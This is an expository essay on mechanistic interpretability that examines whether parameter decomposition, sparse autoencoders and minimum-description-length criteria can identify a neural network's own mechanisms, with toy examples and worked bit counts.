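# Parameter decomposition and description length: can they identify a neural network's own mechanisms?

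## What it would mean for a network to have one correct set of parts

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for splitting a trained neural network into the pieces its computation uses. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a network's internals to work out how it turns inputs into outputs. Developers don't design these internals. They set up a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and the finished network works without anyone knowing how. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the job as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into simpler parts, guess what each part does, and then test the guess. The field has no agreed method for choosing the parts.

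Most current methods choose a set of parts by minimising a loss, a single number that measures how bad a proposed set is. The loss may count how many parts each input needs, how long a description of the parts would be, or how much the network's output changes when parts are removed. The set that minimises the loss may be one the network already had, or it may mostly reflect what somebody wrote into the loss. The difference is easier to see in a very small network.

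### A network with five features and two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network that takes in five numbers $x$, squeezes them into two, and tries to restore the five:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

$W$ is a weight matrix, a table of numbers with two rows and five columns. $W^\top$ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The ten entries of $W$ and the five of $b$ are the network's weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards. The two numbers in $h$ are activations, which change with the input. Each of the five numbers in the input gives the strength, between 0 and 1, of a feature, which is a property that a piece of data may have, such as a floppy ear in a picture.

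The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can have, so $W$ has rank two at most. A rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, takes the amount of its input that lies along one direction and outputs that amount along one direction. Every matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways.

When the features were present most of the time, training kept the two most important ones, placed them at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, and the five columns of $W$ pointed to the corners of a pentagon. In this arrangement, called superposition, the network represents more features than it has dimensions, and the features interfere with each other to some extent.

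Suppose the columns all have length 1 and only feature 1 is present, at full strength. Before the bias $b$ is added, its own output is 1, its two neighbours on the pentagon get 0.31 each, and the other two features get −0.81 each. A bias of −0.31 followed by the ReLU reduces feature 1's output to 0.69 and sets the others to 0. If features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength, however, both come out as 0, and feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, comes out as 0.31. Such interference is tolerable only if features rarely occur together.

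One can split $W$ into two rows, one for each number in $h$, or into five columns, one for each feature. Either way, the pieces have rank one and add up exactly to $W$. The columns seem the better choice of parts because, when only feature 1 is present, one can set the other four columns to zero in both places where $W$ appears without changing the output. Setting a row to zero almost always changes the output. Parameter decomposition starts from this observation, though in a real network nobody knows the features beforehand.

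### Neurons, attention heads and layers

Large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or part of a word), and each layer adds to this vector. Attention heads add information from other tokens. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are its neurons.

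The architecture defines these units, and early work took them as the parts to study. Sharkey and colleagues review why this worked poorly. Many neurons and attention heads are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Some representations seem to spread over several layers, while experiments that edit single layers suggest that a whole layer is too coarse a unit. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network, though perfectly accurate, is much longer than it needs to be and has polysemantic parts.

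Superposition would explain the polysemantic neurons, since a layer that represents more features than it has neurons must use some neurons for more than one feature. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, points out that polysemantic neurons alone do not establish it, and that the methods built to undo superposition can return interpretable features even when there is no superposition.

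### Learned dictionaries

If the architecture does not supply good parts, one can try to learn them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors $a$ of a larger one:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

Each entry of $f$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. The function $\sigma$ keeps the entries of $f$ from going negative. The penalty $S$ grows as more latents are active, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries. An SAE with five latents could give each corner of the pentagon its own direction and describe most non-zero inputs with one active latent. Principal component analysis,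 an older method, returns at most two directions from a two-dimensional space.

A transcoder has the same architecture but learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace that MLP (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). Both kinds of dictionary tend to give units that people find easier to interpret than neurons.

Neurons are still poor units, but perhaps not as poor as the field had assumed. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 published transcoders and found that many latents are near copies of single neurons. They counted a latent as a copy if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of one neuron (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). In late layers, these copies supply around half of all latent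 activity. Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the 50 or so most active neurons in each MLP and corrected the result with one trained linear map. This changed the model's predictions less than using transcoders did, although the transcoders reproduced the layer's output more accurately. Neurons did badly on narrow concepts. The latent selected for a given two-word phrase really fired on that phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the selected neuron did so in almost none.

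### Stitching, meta-SAEs and the Einstein latent

Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list a network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) made this hope testable by defining a set of units as canonical if it is unique (there are no alternative versions), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

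To test completeness, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents, and "stitched" them by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. The reconstruction error falls if the smaller dictionary lacked what the added latent represents, and rises if the dictionary already represented it. Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by their similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller SAE and called those below 0.7 novel. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel relative to the smallest, and adding them cut the smallest SAE's error by almost 10%. One of them fires on "make sure", and the most similar latents in the 768-latent dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3 to it. The shortage does not end within this range of sizes, since the error falls from 2.72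 to 1.14 across the eight SAEs and is still falling at the last step.

The latents above the threshold show feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one when the dictionary grows. In an example that Leask and colleagues take from earlier work by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, is replaced in a larger dictionary by three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled *several* latents in the smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations, whereas splitting alone might only mean that the larger dictionary describes the same things in finer detail.

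Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to represent a blue square. A dictionary of nine latents, one for each pairing of colour and shape, needs only one. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine-latent dictionary, even though it contains no new information.

To see whether real latents were combinations like this, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on another SAE's dictionary. This meta-SAE rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. It decomposed the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, space and astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the active meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the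 time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance in the directions, so those pieces leave out a good part of what makes up the Einstein latent. A meta-SAE is also a sparse dictionary of a chosen size, so its results are good evidence that the larger SAE's latents can be divided, but no evidence that the meta-latents are the smallest units. The 0.7 threshold is a choice too; Leask and colleagues lowered it to 0.4 for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. They leave open whether networks have canonical units, but conclude that training ever larger SAEs is unlikely to find them, and they advise choosing a size to suit the task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend SAEs on similarly practical grounds, as tools for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for.

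### Four tests

To test whether a decomposition is unique, we can rerun the method from a new random seed, allow it more parts, change a coefficient in the loss, or rewrite the network's weights without changing what the network computes. A canonical decomposition should stay the same each time, apart from how its parts are labelled.

The random seed sets a method's starting point and is unrelated to the network under study. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds, then matched latents between runs so that differences in order would not count. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents had a counterpart in the other run, and for a smaller SAE on Pythia 160M, 42% did. Leask and colleagues report 94% between GPT-2 SAEs of equal size, probably because they used smaller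 dictionaries and an older type of SAE, which Paulo and Belrose also found to be more stable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a latent reappears in another run about 75% of the time on average. Most latents recur nearly always, but a smaller group almost never does. The latents in this smaller group have little effect on the model's predictions, and together they span much the same subspace in every run. A method can therefore partly pass this test by finding the same subspace each time, even if the directions it picks within that subspace depend on the seed.

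A method should also find the same parts when it is given more capacity. Zhang and Wang (2026) explain in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that a dictionary with fewer latents than there are concepts must omit or merge some concepts, while one with more must leave latents idle or duplicate them. Idle latents would be fine, but SAEs use the spare latents to split and combine concepts.

We can't expect a method to find the same parts at every value of its coefficients. At $\lambda = 0$ nothing pushes an SAE towards sparsity, and at a very large $\lambda$ all its latents switch off. It is fairer to require that the parts stay the same over a wide range of values. The coloured shapes show how a method could fail even this test. Suppose it adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent on each input and $\mu$ for each entry in the dictionary. Over $N$ inputs, the total penalty is $2\lambda N +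 6\mu$ for the six-latent dictionary and $\lambda N + 9\mu$ for the nine-latent one, so the six-latent dictionary has the lower penalty exactly when $\lambda N < 3\mu$. Both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, so the choice between them depends on the two coefficients and the amount of data. Description length, the subject of the next section, is an attempt to set such coefficients by counting bits.

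Different sets of weights can compute the same function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged. One can swap two neurons along with their connections, or double the weights into a ReLU neuron and halve the weights out of it. Inside attention, one can apply an invertible matrix to the queries and undo it in the keys. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) adds duplication, which means copying a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. After a duplication, a good method should presumably report one part spread over two neurons.

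*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) shows that a standard tool for estimating the number of significant dimensions in a set of activations can fail when the coordinates change. In one controlled comparison, changing the coordinates altered the tool's estimate in 1,141 of 1,200 cases, although the spectrum it is meant to assess stayed the same.

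In the five-feature network, replacing $W$ with $RW$, where $R$ is any rotation, rotates $h$ and leaves every output the same. The column pieces rotate with $W$ and still handle one feature each, while the row pieces become different mixtures of features. This counts against the rows but does not prove that the columns are right. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, has no seed, dictionary size or coefficient, and its pieces also rotate with $W$. If the two singular values differ, it passes all four tests here, yet it returns two pieces that mix the five features. A canonical decomposition must therefore pass the tests and also capture something true about the computation.

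### The question for parameter decomposition

An SAE's loss includes no check on whether the network itself treats blue squares as a category. Parameter decomposition tries to add one. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) assume little about what a mechanism is, except that a network does not use all of its mechanisms equally on every input. They look for parts that sum to the network's weights, where only a few parts are needed on any one input and ablating the rest (scaling them towards zero) in any combination preserves the output.

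These requirements rule out the blue-square trick, at least in theory. If the network handles colour and shape separately, each of the nine combined parts must contain all the weights for its colour and its shape, so the nine parts add up to three times the real weights. A tenth part could subtract the surplus, but then the output would be wrong whenever that unneeded part was left in.

Whoever designs the loss must still decide what "few" means, how simple a part should be, and how much weight each requirement gets. Braun and colleagues write of finding a network's mechanisms "if such mechanisms exist", and Bushnaq and colleagues add in a footnote that one would first have to accept, philosophically, that networks beyond toy size have them. It is not yet clear whether a method that defines parts by what the computation uses can pass the four tests, or whether choosing the loss's terms and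 coefficients merely replaces the choice SAE users make when they pick a dictionary size.

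## Description length and the sparse autoencoders chosen by it

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose, among explanations of the same data, the one that lets you write the data down in the fewest bits. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, started from the fact that the number of digits needed to write down a series of measurements depends on the model assumed to have produced them. Minimising that number therefore gives both the values of the model's parameters and how many there should be.

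Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that this should work because any regularity in data can be used to shorten their description. A one-line program can print a string of 10,000 bits that only repeats 0001, whereas the shortest program for 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has to list them all. Description length is attractive for interpretability because bits give a common unit for penalties that otherwise need separate coefficients, such as those on the number of active latents and the size of the dictionary.

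### Two-part codes

In the simplest form of MDL, a sender transmits a hypothesis $H$ and then the data $D$, encoded with the help of $H$. The best hypothesis is the one that minimises

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where $L$ is a length in bits. Grünwald's example is fitting a polynomial to points on a graph. $L(H)$ is the cost of the polynomial's coefficients, and $L(D \mid H)$ is the cost of correcting its error at each point. A straight line is cheap to send but leaves large errors. A polynomial that passes through every point leaves none, but it needs about as many coefficients as there are points. The total is usually smallest somewhere in between.

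The standard way to compute $L(D \mid H)$ is to use a code that takes $-\log_2 P(D \mid H)$ bits, where $P(D \mid H)$ is the probability that $H$ gives the data. An event with probability 1/8 therefore takes 3 bits. $L(H)$ has no such standard method. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, which could make the choice of hypothesis arbitrary.

Grünwald's answer is a later version called refined MDL, which encodes the data with a whole family of hypotheses at once and never sends a particular $H$. Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*, show that three ways of building such a code give the same length, up to terms that vanish as the data grow. In its basic form, however, refined MDL compares a finite number of families that meet certain regularity conditions. The work on SAEs uses two-part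 codes, so the objection still applies there. Another problem for neural networks is that a two-part code must round the weights to some precision, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that the choice of precision changes the balance between the two terms.

### The invariance theorem

For general-purpose programming languages, there is a limit to how much the choice of language can matter. The Kolmogorov complexity $K_A(D)$ is the length of the shortest program in language $A$ that prints $D$ and then halts. Kolmogorov, Chaitin and Solomonoff independently proved in the 1960s that for any two such languages there is a constant $c$ with

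$$|K_A(D) - K_B(D)| \le c \quad \text{for every } D.$$

This holds because an interpreter for $B$ written in $A$ can be put in front of any $B$ program to make an $A$ program that prints the same data. The same works in the other direction, so the constant is roughly the length of the longer interpreter, which doesn't depend on $D$.

With enough data, the constant becomes a negligible share of the total, but it can still change the result of a close comparison. Suppose one decomposition of a network is $d$ bits shorter than another in language $A$. In language $B$, each length may differ by up to $c$, possibly in opposite directions, so the first decomposition is guaranteed to remain shorter only if $d$ is greater than $2c$. This threshold can be large, because an interpreter can easily take many thousands of bits.

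If a decomposition saves one bit on every input, its total saving will exceed this margin once there are enough inputs. A saving in the description of the parts, such as listing three fewer directions, does not grow with the number of inputs, and a change of language can eliminate it. Grünwald raises the same worry about small samples, where accidents of a language's syntax can determine which hypothesis is chosen.

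Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, so practical MDL uses narrower codes, which the theorem does not cover. Two such codes can differ by a few bits on every input, so the difference in total length grows with the amount of data. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) brings the theorem closer to practice by defining a class of two-part codes for neural networks whose shortest lengths agree up to a constant. It also stresses that much freedom remains in specifying such a code, particularly in choosing the prior over the weights, which determines how many bits each setting of the weights takes.

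### Counting the bits of a sparse code

Before an SAE has a description length, somebody has to choose a code, a numerical precision, a tolerated error and a dataset. Take an SAE with 16,384 latents, 50 of them active on a typical input, and store each activation in 8 bits. Since $2^{14} = 16{,}384$, naming one latent takes 14 bits, and a whole input takes

$$50 \times (14 + 8) = 1{,}100 \text{ bits.}$$

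Sending all 16,384 activations at 8 bits each, zeros included, would take 131,072 bits. Comparing against that figure makes the SAE look more efficient than it is, because nobody would send the zeros. If the original activation vector has 768 numbers, as in GPT-2 Small, sending it directly at the same precision takes 6,144 bits.

A more efficient code shortens the message without changing the SAE. The order in which the sender lists the 50 latents carries no information, so the sender can instead number all the possible sets of 50 and send the number of the right set. This takes 486 bits instead of 700 and reduces the total to 886. Storing activations in 4 bits instead of 8 would reduce the original 1,100 bits to 900 but increase the error. The message length also depends on the dataset, which determines how many latents are active and how often each one is.

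The counts so far leave out the dictionary, and without it the comparison goes badly wrong. Suppose there are a million activation vectors and the dictionary simply has one latent for each, pointing exactly at that vector. Only one latent is ever active and its activation is always the same, so the sender needs only an index, which takes about 20 bits. By this count, a list of the data beats every real SAE. Counting the dictionary, at 768 numbers of 8 bits per direction, gives a different order:

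| Way of sending a million vectors | Code per input (bits) | Dictionary per input (bits) | Total per input (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 6,144 | 0 | 6,144 |
| SAE with 16,384 latents, 50 active | 1,100 | 101 | 1,201 |
| One latent per vector | 20 | 6,144 | 6,164 |

The one-latent-per-vector dictionary now gives a slightly longer description than using no dictionary. The SAE still has an unfair advantage because it reconstructs the vectors only approximately. Its description must also include its dictionary, so with fewer than about 20,000 vectors, sending them directly would be shorter.

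### SAEs as lossy compression

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied MDL to SAEs. They treat an SAE as a lossy compression scheme, which gives up some accuracy for a shorter message, much as JPEG does with pictures. A sender wants to transmit activation vectors to a friend who will accept an error of up to $\varepsilon$. The sender transmits the latents $z$ for every vector and, once, the decoder that turns latents back into vectors:

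$$DL = |z|_{\text{bits}} + |\mathrm{Dec}|_{\text{bits}}$$

The best SAE, called an MDL-SAE, is the one with the smallest $DL$ among those whose error stays below $\varepsilon$. The error may be either the reconstruction error or the rise in the language model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activations.

Ayonrinde and colleagues then drop the decoder term, because the sender transmits the decoder only once and the latents every time. This leaves an upper bound for each input:

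$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Here $L_0$ is the average number of active latents, $B$ the number of bits per activation and $D$ the number of latents in the dictionary. Researchers usually compare SAEs by their $L_0$ at a given error. This favors wider dictionaries, which can usually reach the same error with fewer active latents. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one latent per input has the lowest possible $L_0$ but explains nothing. The formula counters this preference for wider dictionaries because $\log_2 D$ rises as $L_0$ falls.

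They illustrate the trade-off with a published SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, which has about 25,000 latents, 65 of them active. At 7 bits per activation, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. At the sparse extreme, they imagine a latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, and report that this takes 13,993 bits. They acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance, while both alternatives are exact.

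The figure of 13,993 bits doesn't follow from the formula in *Interpretability as Compression*. A reader of the forum version couldn't reproduce it, and an author replied that they had multiplied the 1,999 bits for the index by the 7 bits for the activation. The formula adds them, which gives 2,006. With that correction, the sparse extreme takes fewer bits than sending the activations directly, but still more than the SAE. A more realistic sparse extreme takes fewer bits than the SAE, because a dictionary that just lists the data needs no latents for sequences that never occur. For a million vectors, the formula gives 27 bits, compared with 1,405 for the SAE. Dropping the decoder term is reasonable when the dictionary has a fixed size and the dataset keeps growing. It isn't reasonable when the dictionary can grow with the dataset, which is the case Ayonrinde and colleagues want the criterion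 to exclude.

Short messages are not always readable, as anyone who has opened a ZIP file in a text editor knows. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement called independent additivity: the explanation of several active latents should be roughly the sum of the explanations of each. With tens of thousands of latents there are hundreds of millions of pairs, and nobody could learn what each pair means. The requirement allows ordinary linear decoders and excludes most nonlinear ones, even though a nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further. It also affects the counting, because the length of a message becomes the sum of the lengths for its latents. For a latent that is simply on or off, and on with probability $p$, the average length is the entropy

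$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

So part of the objective comes from what human readers can cope with. It is sensible to want explanations that people can follow, but this has nothing to do with how the network computes. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging explanations in interpretability, uses the same bit count to measure how concise an SAE's explanation is.

### Strokes in handwritten digits

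In the full procedure, one first fixes a tolerated error, trains a set of SAEs that stay within it, and rounds their activations as coarsely as the tolerance allows. One then computes the entropy of each latent from the distribution of its rounded values and chooses the SAE with the smallest total entropy.

Ayonrinde and colleagues did this on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs. They trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities, typically for more than 1,000 passes through the data, and compared those that reached a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. Rounding each active latent to about 5 bits changed the error by only about 0.0001, so that precision was enough.

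Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, or dense patterns like those from principal component analysis. Their description length grew in proportion to $L_0$. Wide SAEs with few active latents learned something close to whole digits from the dataset, and needed many bits to identify which latents were active. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

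The result is encouraging because a person would probably choose strokes too. But this is the only experiment in the paper with newly trained SAEs, and they compressed images rather than a network's activations, so it can't show whether a network would compute with strokes. Handwritten digits also have no known correct set of parts, so the case for strokes is that they look sensible and reusable. The experiment does show that description length can have a minimum at a moderate dictionary width, whereas selecting for sparsity alone would keep favoring wider dictionaries.

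Separate evidence from language models suggests that the lowest $L_0$ is a poor target. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that SAEs with too few active latents mix correlated features into the same latent. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the latents detected known concepts best at an $L_0$ just above the point where the dictionary's directions suddenly became more similar to one another.

### Feature splitting

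Ayonrinde and colleagues also use description length to decide when feature splitting is worthwhile. In their toy model, inputs may have property A, property B, both or neither. One possible dictionary has a latent for A and a latent for B, and both are active when both properties are present. Another has three latents, for A alone, B alone, and A and B together, and at most one is active at a time. The three-latent dictionary always has the lower $L_0$, so a sparsity penalty favours it.

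By their formulas for description length, a separate latent for a combination is worth having when the combination is common enough. Suppose A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, they coincide on 1% of inputs. The two-latent dictionary then takes $2H(0.10) = 0.938$ bits per input and the three-latent one takes $2H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954$, so splitting makes the description longer. If A and B coincide on 5% of inputs, the three-latent dictionary takes only $3H(0.05) = 0.859$ bits, so splitting makes the description shorter. This rule is sound for compression but weaker as a rule about networks, because a combination can be common in the data without the network processing it as a unit.

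The coloured shapes from the previous section are a harder case. If all nine combinations are equally common, the six separate latents take $6H(1/3) = 5.51$ bits per input to describe, and the nine combined ones take $9H(1/9) = 4.53$ bits. The nine-latent dictionary therefore gives the shorter description, even though colour and shape are independent.

This happens because the code counts every latent separately, so it cannot use the fact that only one colour is present at a time. This wastes more bits for the six-latent dictionary. Each input contains only $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits of information, and a code that named the colour and then the shape would need no more than that. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a similar example with two colours and two shapes. It argues that building the colour-and-shape structure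 into the method would be cheating, because the activations alone do not reveal whether later layers read colour and shape separately.

Including the dictionary's own bits in the total changes the answer again. Each direction takes 768 numbers of 8 bits, so the nine-latent dictionary's three extra directions add 18,432 bits, while it saves 0.98 bits per input. The six-latent dictionary therefore gives the shorter total for up to about 18,800 inputs, and the nine-latent dictionary does beyond that. Measuring in bits has replaced the two coefficients $\lambda$ and $\mu$, as hoped, but the preferred parts now depend on how many inputs someone collected, even though the network is unchanged.

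MDL's developers regard this as normal. In an example of Grünwald's, the data come from an exponential curve, and MDL selects polynomials of increasing degree as the sample grows, although the curve stays the same. Grünwald says MDL is a strategy for learning from limited data, not a claim that simple models are more likely to be true. Rissanen went further and rejected methods that assume a true state of nature behind the data. Grünwald does want MDL to find the truth in the ideal case where one of the candidate hypotheses is true, but only as a sanity check. Reading the shortest description as the network's own set of parts therefore requires an assumption that MDL does not supply.

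Related concepts cause another kind of splitting. All birds are animals, so a sparse dictionary benefits from having one latent for birds and another for all other animals. Researchers call this feature absorption when a general latent develops gaps that narrower latents fill. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) discusses an example in which a latent for words starting with S does not activate on "short" because "short" has its own latent. It describes absorption as a special case of splitting in which one of the narrower categories is "none of the others".

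Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest shortening the description by sending "animal" first and then, only when an animal is present, whether it is a bird. If half of all inputs contain animals and a quarter contain birds, separate latents for "bird" and "other animal" take 1.62 bits per input, and the hierarchical code takes 1.5. The hierarchical code is never longer, whatever the frequencies, although it has more active latents on average (0.75 against 0.5 in this example). *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *Tree SAE* (2026) both develop dictionaries with several levels of generality, and attribute splitting, absorption and composite latents such as "red triangle" to the sparsity objective.

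### Blocks instead of single directions

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, put description length to a larger test. They use it to compare ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose unit is a block of several directions. A block can represent a concept that varies in more than one way, such as the orientation of a curve, where an SAE would need many latents for different orientations. For an activation $x$, a dictionary $D$ with $G$ blocks, $k$ of them active, and $N$ inputs, they count

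$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{1}{N}L(D).$$

The terms are the bits needed to specify which blocks are active, the coordinates $z$ inside those blocks, the residual $r$ that the blocks fail to explain, and a share of the dictionary. The tolerated error is $\delta$. This count includes the dictionary, which Ayonrinde and colleagues left out, and it includes the residual so that dictionaries with different errors can be compared.

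Grouping directions into blocks saves bits mainly when specifying which directions are active. If 48 of 16,384 directions are active, specifying them individually takes about 469 bits, whereas specifying 12 active blocks of four out of 4,096 takes about 115. The sender transmits 48 coordinates in both cases. Larger blocks also leave a smaller residual, but each active block has more coordinates to send.

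On activations from DINOv3, a vision model, blocks gave shorter descriptions than an ordinary SAE at every dictionary width and sparsity level that Fel and colleagues tried. The best block size was between two and four directions. When they allowed blocks of up to 16 directions, the average block still used only about three. On synthetic data they built from known curved shapes, the blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with 53% for a TopK SAE.

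Researchers have long known that InceptionV1, an older vision model, has neurons that each detect curves in a narrow range of orientations. SAE latents divide the orientations even more finely, while a single block covers all of them. Fel and colleagues conclude that the many SAE latents are an artefact of the method. Their result is good evidence that description length can correct a wrong assumption about the shape of the parts, provided that someone includes the better shape among the candidates. If they had compared only SAEs, they would have found the best SAE but not learned that a better kind of dictionary existed. A block does not determine its individual directions, because any rotation of them within the block describes the activations equally well, so Fel and colleagues treat the whole subspace as the unit.

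Good compression can also favour latents that mix concepts. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study a toy model in which they know the true concepts and the SAE has too few latents to give each concept its own. With three concepts and two latents, for example, the SAE can give concepts 2 and 3 a latent each and ignore concept 1, or it can replace the latent for concept 2 with one for concepts 1 and 2 together. If both latents may be active at once, the mixed version has the lower error exactly when concept 2 occurs more often with concept 1 than without it. In a small simulation with four concepts and three latents, the SAE started with nearly pure latents, and training turned them into mixtures because this reduced the error.

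Mencattini and colleagues measure the length of a message by the number of active latents and leave out the dictionary, so their calculations concern sparsity more than full description length. Their more general theorem is less surprising, since the best dictionary with only pure latents can't be shorter or more accurate than the best dictionary overall. They also checked nine published measures of SAE quality against the predicted trade-off, and none clearly followed it. On TopK SAEs for Gemma, automated interpretability scores moved in the opposite direction from the prediction in 89% of comparisons. The problem might be with the scores, or with testing them against the theorem, which describes the best possible SAE at each budget and not every trained SAE.

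### Which errors count

All these comparisons hold the error fixed, but choosing its level takes judgement. Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and measured how well simple classifiers could still use them. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffered until the activations had lost about 20% of their variance, but depth estimation tolerated a loss of only about 10%. The permissible error therefore depends on the researcher's task. Their conclusion is robust to this choice, because blocks did better at both levels.

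The same SAE might not be best at every tolerance. A commenter on the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* asked whether one SAE could be better at a coarse tolerance and another at a fine one. An author expected this to happen when all activations use the same precision, but had not tested it rigorously. If the curves do cross, we can't say which SAE is best without first choosing a tolerance.

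Two reconstructions can also have the same total error but lose different information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves this with a two-dimensional example in which two reconstructions have equal squared error and equal sparsity, but each preserves a different coordinate better. Deshpande then trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 Small, with an added penalty for changes in what linear classifiers can read from the activations. In three pairs of runs, this reduced the loss of readable information by 10.6% to 11.4%, with no increase in reconstruction error. The gain was uneven across classification targets, and a test on a Pythia model found no improvement for classifiers restricted to a few latents. Even so, the result means that a tolerance has to specify which kinds of error matter as well as how much error is allowed.

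Once the code, precision, tolerance and data are fixed, description length does settle something useful. It gives a principled way to choose the width and sparsity of an SAE, where researchers would otherwise rely on habit or on the look of the latents. It may also break ties. *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* points out that the same vector can have two sparse codes with equal error and equal $L_0$. If a dictionary contains directions $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3 = f_2 - \alpha f_1$, then

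$$f_1 + f_2 = (1+\alpha)f_1 + f_3,$$

and both sides use two latents. Description length favours the side whose activations are more typical of those latents. The post's example from a published SAE for Gemma 2 is less convincing, because $\alpha$ is only about 0.01 there. The two codes are then almost the same, and their very different verbal explanations probably say more about the quality of the automatic labels than about any real ambiguity.

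### Describing activations and describing a network

The formula depends only on the activations, not on what the rest of the network does with them. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* therefore distinguishes features of the activations, which give them a short description, from features of the model, which the network's own computations use. The post supports the distinction with several thought experiments.

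In one example, a network receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and processes them as unrelated inputs. In the data, however, all the pairs happen to lie on a complicated curve. A good compression scheme should use the curve, because it allows a shorter description of the activations, but the network's computation doesn't use it. In another example, a layer of ten ReLU neurons approximates $x^2$, and the next weight matrix uses only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space. That direction matters because of the weights that use it, so nothing would lead an SAE trained only on the activations to pick it out.

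The post does not measure how often such cases arise in trained networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) provides some indirect evidence that they are a practical concern. Its metrics test how well a written explanation of a latent matches the inputs that activate it, and SAEs trained on transformers with random weights score about as well as SAEs trained on the activations of trained transformers. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so whatever makes its latents interpretable must come from the data or the architecture. Latents from trained networks may still reflect learned mechanisms, but a short, readable description of the activations is poor evidence that they do.

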